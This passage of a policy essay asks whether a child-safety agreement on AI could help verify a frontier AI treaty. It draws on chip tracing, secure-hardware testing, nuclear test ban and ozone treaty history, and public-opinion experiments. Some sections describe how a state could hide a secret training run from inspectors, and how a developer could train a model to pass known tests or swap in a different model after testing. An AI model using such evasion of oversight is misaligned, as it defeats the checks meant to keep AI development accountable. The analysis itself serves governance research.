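In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state could also disguise a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites holding 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

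These sizes are far above the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft. Governments could track new chips from the factory, but enforcing such a limit on chips already in private hands would depend heavily on honest declarations and informants.

### What could transfer

A child-safety agreement would help most with verifying rules on models that a developer has declared. The table is based on a fairly strong agreement, with outside testing before release. The Paris charter on AI for children, under which companies test their own products, would help much less.

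| Part of a child-safety agreement | For testing a declared frontier model | For finding a secret training run | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access for outside testers | Reusable, if the law covers unreleased models | Irrelevant | A right to question a model is not a right to enter a data centre |
| Accredited laboratories | Partly reusable | Irrelevant | The rules on independence carry over, but tests for weapons risks need other experts and tighter security |
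| Shared test methods | Partly reusable | Irrelevant | Long conversations and repeated trials are useful for many risks, but the questions and pass marks differ |
| Incident reporting | Reusable, with new categories | Partly reusable | Developers can report dangerous behaviour by the same route, and a protected line could take tips from insiders |
| Protection of trade secrets | Reusable | Partly reusable | Both need confidentiality rules, but data centres also hold state secrets |
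| Trained staff | Partly reusable | Mostly irrelevant | Chatbot testers understand models, but few know about chips, power supplies or smuggling |

Protecting trade secrets is the most promising area of overlap because child-safety tests and frontier AI tests face the same problem. A company does not want testers to copy its model, and testers do not want the company to see their questions in advance and train the model to pass. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a solution with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Each side encrypts its data, and secure hardware runs a program that both have approved and releases only the result. A child-safety laboratory could use the same arrangement and gain skill in running it. A powerful state might still be able to break into the hardware, and it would have much more reason to do so for a frontier model than for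 an AI homework tutor.

Shared test methods are less promising because neither field has a measurement that settles disputes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Experts from both countries could check such a reading, but no equivalent measurement shows whether an AI model will cause harm. Child-safety testers could help by establishing how many trials a fair test needs and how to resolve disagreements about the results.

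The OPCW is a better source of experience for work on chips than a child-safety laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a strong analogy between the OPCW's controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons and controls on computing power.

### A laboratory looks for a secret training run

Suppose governments have certified a laboratory to test a children's chatbot. The members of a new treaty on frontier AI then ask the laboratory to confirm that one state is not secretly using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model.

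The laboratory first runs its usual tests on the state's public chatbots, and they all pass. They would be just as likely to pass if the secret run existed, so the result should not change anyone's estimate of whether it does. A public chatbot that was suddenly much better than expected might suggest undeclared training, but a state that wanted secrecy would not release it.

The laboratory next asks for the records of the state's declared data centres. Its software engineers can look for contradictions in them, but to check whether the records are true, they would have to repeat some of the work on trusted computers and compare the total work with the power the chips used. The laboratory has neither the trusted computers nor the right to install power meters.

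Even perfect records would cover only declared sites. A thousand H100s running for 30 days would also provide 720,000 chip-hours, enough to reach the limit. They would fit in a building that draws about one megawatt and looks from above like many other commercial buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a comparison between cloud companies and banks, since both can check their customers, but notes that such checks do not help when an organisation uses its own chips. The laboratory would need customs records, electricity data, satellite images and informants to have much chance of finding the building, and even specialist inspectors with all of these might miss it.

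The laboratory's incident hotline might be its most useful asset. An engineer on the secret project could call it if the hotline accepted reports about training and the engineer believed the promise of protection. The engineer might reasonably doubt that promise in a state determined to hide the project.

The laboratory can therefore report only that the products it tested met the child-safety standard. It should refuse to certify anything about secret training, because the state could present the certificate as proof of innocence. Its skills would be useful if inspectors found the secretly trained model by other means and wanted to know how dangerous it was, or if a different treaty required developers to submit models for testing before release.

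### How many violations each agreement can miss

Child-safety regulators can do a lot of good without catching every violation. Suppose they detect 90% of unsafe chatbots before release. The rest could harm children, perhaps severely, but complaints would probably draw attention to them, and regulators could take them off the market.

The same detection rate is much less reassuring for a limit on dangerous models. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting each of ten secret projects, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the most serious fears about frontier AI are right, one missed project could cause a catastrophe, and nobody could recall a model that had already spread. The time to respond also shrinks during a pause, as in Gan's model, so annual tests that suited chatbots might find a violation too late.

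Imperfect checks can still deter cheating, as Gan's example showed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets a demanding aim, such as making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long, but accepts that weaker measures can help in combination. Officials who moved from child safety to frontier AI would have to learn to combine several independent checks and treat small discrepancies as possible signs of a large violation.

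### Consent and disclosure

The best reply to these objections is that governments lack political consent to outside access and the habit of disclosing problems more than they lack testing skills. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. If inspectors could enter every data centre, count the chips and install cameras, governments could verify a lot without waiting for better hardware. Child-safety testing might make such access seem more normal. Company lawyers would learn what outsiders can see without stealing secrets, and officials would get used to reporting failures to other governments.

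Arms control offers some support for starting this way. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI, and point to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced risk through openness before or without any agreed arms reductions. There are also signs of interest in frontier AI itself. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) explores how the two countries could check each other's commitments, though its methods still need research and testing.

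These developments also weaken the reply, because none of them depended on a child-safety agreement. Consent to one kind of access does not imply consent to another. A government gives up little when foreigners test a chatbot that anyone can download. Access to a developer's code and model is far more sensitive, and governments might one day guard both as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* already describes the talks between Washington and Beijing as vulnerable to concerns about access and verification.

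Export controls have the opposite weakness. Avellar and Grunewald see them as a chance to test methods that a broader AI agreement could use. Inspectors who track exported chips do practise the skills it would need. But the United States imposes these controls to hold back China, so they are unlikely to make China more willing to admit inspectors.

A child-safety agreement could build both consent and relevant skills if inspectors also confirmed that the model running in a company's data centre is the one they tested. Without this check, a company could submit a well-behaved chatbot for testing before release and sell a different one. Inspectors would gain experience with chips, secure hardware and company secrets, which a frontier treaty needs. However, child-safety regulators can more cheaply test the product again once it is on sale, so negotiators would probably include data-centre checks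 only if they already had frontier AI in mind.

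## Whether small agreements lead to larger ones or replace them

Even if a child-safety agreement trains few of the inspectors that a frontier treaty needs, it might change the politics of frontier AI. Governments might get used to negotiating about AI, or they and their voters might decide that they have done enough. Past treaties show how real governments behaved, but not how they would have behaved without the first treaty. Researchers can compare choices with and without a first agreement in experiments, though mostly with members of the public making hypothetical choices.

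### The partial test ban of 1963

The 1963 ban on all but underground nuclear tests is a natural case for examining whether a small agreement crowds out a larger one, because it gave a popular campaign part of what it wanted. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe how governments came to settle for a partial ban. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then stopped full-scale testing for nearly three years while they negotiated, but could not agree on inspections.

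In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and insisted on a complete ban. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer and accepted a partial ban instead. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

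Negotiators finished the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly because they left out underground tests, which were harder to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory, so the treaty created no inspectorate and gave neither country practice in admitting foreign inspectors. When governments returned to negotiating a ban on underground tests, they still had to agree on inspections, which they had failed to do in 1963.

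Kennedy also made concessions at home to win support for the treaty. He promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. An essay in The New York Review of Books later called the result "a bonanza for the military", because underground testing helped perfect missiles with several warheads. Concessions made for a small agreement can obstruct a larger one even if the public stays interested. AI developers might similarly accept rules on children's chatbots in return for a promise not to limit training.

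#### Did the treaty dissolve public pressure?

Kimball and Boese write that the treaty "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a full ban by ending the most visible part of the arms race. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) documents the fall in American interest. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

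The polls cannot show that the treaty caused this decline, because they are six years apart and the Berlin and Cuban crises came in between. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change of mood in January 1964 and blamed it on the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations with Moscow. Boyer also cites enthusiasm for nuclear power and the growing complexity of nuclear strategy, which few outsiders could follow. The Vietnam War later took up much of the peace movement's energy, but it cannot easily explain why the Student Peace Union collapsed in early 1964, before the United States sent large numbers of troops there.

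Boyer compares the number of American tests in the five years before the treaty with the number in the five years after. The increase makes the treaty look worse than it was, because the earlier period included the long pause in testing.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty most plausibly affected public opinion by removing the fallout, since underground tests gave parents much less to worry about. A treaty that made chatbots safe for children might similarly remove the AI harm that voters notice most, while AI training continued out of public view.

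Public pressure returned nearly two decades later. In June 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York against the nuclear arms race. A delay of that length would matter a great deal for frontier AI.

#### The treaties that followed

Diplomats kept working after the public lost interest, completing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first American–Soviet limits on missiles in 1972. The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, counts these among the partial ban's successors and partly credits popular pressure for a fall in the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,500. However, most of that fall came after 1986, when relations between the superpowers were improving.

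The link between the partial ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also uncertain. The later treaty's preamble refers to the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests. But both superpowers had their own reasons to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, especially after China's first test in 1964. They were much less willing to restrict themselves, and both continued to test underground.

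The Non-Proliferation Treaty did more to bring about a full test ban, partly because its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. That decision gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage over countries that had them. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, as part of a package that called for a full test ban by 1996. The end of the Cold War also helped, since the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

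India then blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996 (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified, according to CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Nine of the 44 had not, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

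Even so, the full ban has some influence. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. That restraint may not last. At the end of August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief warned that new tests could prompt other countries to respond with their own, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

The partial test ban probably weakened public pressure for some years. It is less likely to have prevented a full ban in 1963, because Khrushchev refused even one inspection that July. It may have done the most harm in the later 1960s, when US-Soviet relations were better but few voters were asking for a full ban.

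### The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties grew much faster. In the early 1980s governments tried to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States and several allies wanted to ban most spray-can uses, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained only general promises of research and cooperation. But governments agreed to keep negotiating a protocol, and they adopted one in Montreal in September 1987.

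The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals and now covers nearly 100. The table shows some of the main steps, with the dates that applied to richer countries.

| Year | Change | Did states have to ratify it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve the use of five CFCs by the end of the century and freeze three halons, used in fire extinguishers | Yes |
| 1990 | End the use of these CFCs and most halons by 2000 | No |
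| 1990 | Add other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, and create a fund | Yes |
| 1992 | Bring the end of CFCs forward to 1996 | No |
| 1992 | Add hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which had replaced some CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide | Yes |
| 2007 | End the use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons sooner | No |
| 2016 | Add hydrofluorocarbons | Yes |

#### Why it grew

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through a procedure called an adjustment. An adjustment binds every member about six months after official notice, with no new vote in national parliaments. Members may decide by majority if consensus fails, although they have always reached consensus. Adding a chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty had no comparable procedure. When some of its members tried in 1991 to amend it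 into a full ban, the United States and Britain opposed them, and each of the three original members had a veto.

The restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join, since those that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. As more countries joined, those still outside stood to lose more trade.

Poorer countries objected instead that richer ones had caused most of the damage. They received ten extra years to meet the limits, but China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

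CFC producers could also switch to other products. DuPont, the largest of them, was developing substitutes, and international limits would create a market for them. It came out in favour of limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

An AI agreement could copy some of these features more easily than others. Adjustments would suit a limit on the computing power used in training, which negotiators would need to lower as methods improved. Trade measures could cover chips if the members controlled the supply. A fund would do less to attract the United States and China, which can pay their own costs.

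The largest difference is the availability of substitutes. A company that can no longer sell children a chatbot that imitates a friend could sell them a tutor instead, but a developer that has to stop training more capable models has no replacement product that would obviously earn as much. An agreement on children could therefore expand to cover more products and stricter tests, as the ozone treaty's list of controlled chemicals expanded, without ever limiting the training of more capable models.

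#### Growth beyond the original subject

Most of the protocol's growth stayed within ozone protection. The exception is hydrofluorocarbons, which do almost no damage to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Members added them because they came from the same companies and went into the same equipment as the chemicals already controlled, and because the fund had experience paying for replacements. This is an example of the technical spillover that Haas described.

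It was also an easy case, since the members had helped to create the problem, but they still took seven years to agree after the first proposals in 2009. The closest parallel in AI would be a child-safety body that began testing the same chatbots for other dangers, such as help with making weapons. It would be a much larger step for that body to start looking for secret data centres.

The Vienna Convention's contribution to the Montreal Protocol is hard to measure. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. This "ozone hole" might have led governments to agree to the protocol even without the convention. But the convention at least meant that they already had talks planned when the scientists reported the loss.

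### What treaty histories cannot show

The second treaty followed the first by two years for ozone and 33 years for nuclear tests. The chemical weapons ban followed the biological weapons ban by 21 years, and the cluster munition ban followed the landmine ban by 11. These four sequences differ in the state of relations between the great powers, the military value of what governments gave up, and the difficulty of inspection. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

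They are also famous cases, which may overstate how often narrow treaties lead to larger ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments had signed 100 narrow treaties and that a larger treaty followed 20 of them. If historians wrote about 16 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, a reader of all 24 accounts would see a success rate of two thirds, when the true rate was one fifth.

Even the true rate at which larger treaties follow small ones would not show whether starting small helps, because governments might have reached the larger treaties anyway. Suppose larger treaties followed in 20 of 100 cases. Starting small doubled the rate if governments would otherwise have reached a larger treaty in 10 of those cases, but did harm if they would have reached one in 30. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Kennedy and Khrushchev had not agreed to a partial test ban. The same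 cause can also produce both treaties, as concern about child labour probably did in the 1990s.

The histories rule out the strongest claims on both sides. A small treaty does not always prevent a larger one, since governments eventually signed a full test ban, but it does not reliably lead to a larger one that works. The records can also show how one agreement affected another in a particular case, as with Kennedy's promise to the Joint Chiefs.

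### Experiments on public support

#### A small measure and a carbon tax

In 2019 three behavioural scientists published six experiments on whether a cheap, painless policy reduces support for a costly, effective one. The costly policy was a $40 tax on each ton of carbon emissions. The painless one was a nudge, which steers people without forbidding anything. Electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out.

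In the first three experiments, all participants read about both policies and imagined being a policymaker. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments, participants decided on the two policies one after the other, and the researchers varied the order. The table gives the share of participants who supported the tax.

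| People compared | What the researchers varied | Tax alone or first | With the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Whether the nudge was available | 70% | 55% |
| 401 | The same | 72% | 63% (not significant) |
| 399 | The same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% (not significant) |
| 402 | The same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| 400 | Whether an unrelated pension nudge was available | 44% | 44% |
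| 409 | Which policy came first | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Which policy came first | 76% | 59% |
| 379 | Which policy came first | 70% | 60% (not significant) |

Three of the falls were too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, but the results were in the same direction. Across the environmental experiments, the nudge lowered support for the tax by about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small but politically important effect. People could have both policies, so they did not have to give up the tax to get the nudge. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so people were not simply tired of a second policy.

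People seem to have hoped that the nudge would spare them the cost of a tax. They generally rated it at least as effective as the tax, although it would have cut emissions much less. In the last experiment, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and to 73% when they instead explained that the revenue could reduce other taxes. Support for the nudge did not fall significantly in either case.

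The pension result matters most for AI: a pension nudge did not reduce support for a carbon tax, because it dealt with a different problem. If voters think of children's chatbots and frontier models as one problem called AI, a treaty on children's chatbots might reduce support for limits on training. If they see two separate problems, it should not, but its success would probably do little to build support for a treaty on frontier models either.

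The political effect also depends on where support starts. A fall from 70% to 55% leaves a majority, whereas a fall from 61% to 43% loses it. All of these people were asked about hypothetical laws, most of them online for a small payment, and they might respond differently after living with a real one.

#### Household energy saving

Japan provided a more realistic setting. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, a national campaign asked people to save electricity. Some four years later, Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people, according to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). Half of them ticked the things they had done to save energy on a list. The others either read about the campaign without seeing a list or read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust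 Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

People who had filled in the list were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax. It is unclear from the university's account whether this means 13 percentage points or a smaller, relative drop. Werfel thinks the list made people feel they had already done enough. A list with only one very easy action had no effect, which fits this explanation. When he later gave the list to about 200 people from the other groups, those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. This result is weaker evidence, because people who save a lot of energy may differ from others in many ways.

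Other research finds much less crowding out. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies of what happens after people adopt one green habit. The average effect on support for policies was −0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues followed almost 2,800 Australians between 2021 and 2024. When people's green habits increased in one year, they were neither more nor less likely to support climate policies or join protests the next year, according to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026).

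Crowding out does occur under some conditions. Landcare Research describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, in which information about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in farming. *Moderating spillover* (2021) found that thinking about their own green behaviour rarely reduced people's support for climate policy, and did so only when the costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry.

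That condition is mildly encouraging for supporters of a frontier treaty, because limits on training would fall mainly on a few companies. Voters might still feel they were losing out if they expected more capable AI to bring them better medicine or higher pay. Campaigners can also influence how people see a small measure. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small acts as steps towards a larger goal.

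A treaty on children and AI is more like the energy nudge than like a household habit such as recycling, because it is an action by governments rather than individuals. The carbon tax experiments, which compare one government policy with another, are therefore a better guide than the studies of habits, even though they found more crowding out.

#### Stories about the risks of AI

The closest research on AI tests the opposite worry, that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's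 benefits, and a control group saw none.

The stories about extinction raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, readers rated AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The stories did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI's capacity to cause present harms 0.18 points higher than the control group did.

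In the second experiment, though, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Overall, the experiments are fairly good evidence against a strong distraction effect, at least soon after people read a few headlines.

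Hoes and Gilardi say much less about whether attention to present harms lowers concern about extinction. A chart for the third experiment shows the extinction ratings of the group that read about present harms, but the written results do not compare them with the control group's. The data are public, so another researcher could test the difference. Even then, the result might not apply to treaties. A story about an unsafe chatbot may alarm people about AI in general, while hearing that governments have solved the problem with a treaty may reassure them.

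Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come closer to the stepping-stone argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They argue that campaigns on everyday concerns can create demand for broader rules. But several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and the study did not measure whether people moved by the messages went on to support limits on frontier AI.

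### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether action on present harms from AI lowers support for rules on frontier models. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. One group would read that governments had just signed a treaty protecting children from AI. A second would read about a new treaty on an unrelated subject, such as fishing. A third would read about the children's treaty along with a plain statement that it does not limit the training of frontier models. All participants would then say whether they supported such limits.

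Lower support in the first group than in the second would suggest that the children's treaty crowds out support for frontier rules, while higher support would suggest that it increases it. The third group would show whether honest information prevents crowding out, as it did with the carbon tax. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group, or roughly 4,600 in all, slightly fewer than in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

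The researchers should also ask people how much they care and whether they would contact a politician. Most Americans may have continued to favour a full test ban after 1963, but a government can ignore majority opinion once people stop writing letters about it.

### From citizens to diplomats

Expertise does not seem to prevent crowding out. In the carbon tax experiments, the nudge lowered support for the tax even among public policy graduates, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. But they too were making a hypothetical choice, with no instructions from a minister and no rival government to negotiate with.

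Diplomats who had negotiated a child-safety treaty would know what it left out, which is the information that restored support for the carbon tax. They should therefore be less likely than voters to mistake a small treaty for a complete solution. Their governments might still neglect the frontier talks for practical reasons, such as having too few negotiators who understand AI. A survey cannot measure this effect, because respondents need only a few seconds to answer a second question.

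Public opinion reaches diplomats through political leaders, who respond to it unevenly. In one experiment, researchers sent local politicians data on their constituents' views on climate change. On average, the data did not make the politicians more interested in an event on the subject, although American officials became more responsive to the level of local support.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. But Americans had no clear preference between the two kinds of rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, but did not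 differ on international rules. If these answers carry over to frontier AI, the leaders of the two main AI powers face little public demand specifically for a treaty, so a narrow agreement would have little such demand to reduce.

Public support may matter most at ratification, after diplomats have negotiated a treaty. Kennedy thought he needed strong public support to get the partial test ban through the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19. A treaty on frontier AI would also need a two-thirds majority there, so even a modest loss of public support could defeat it.
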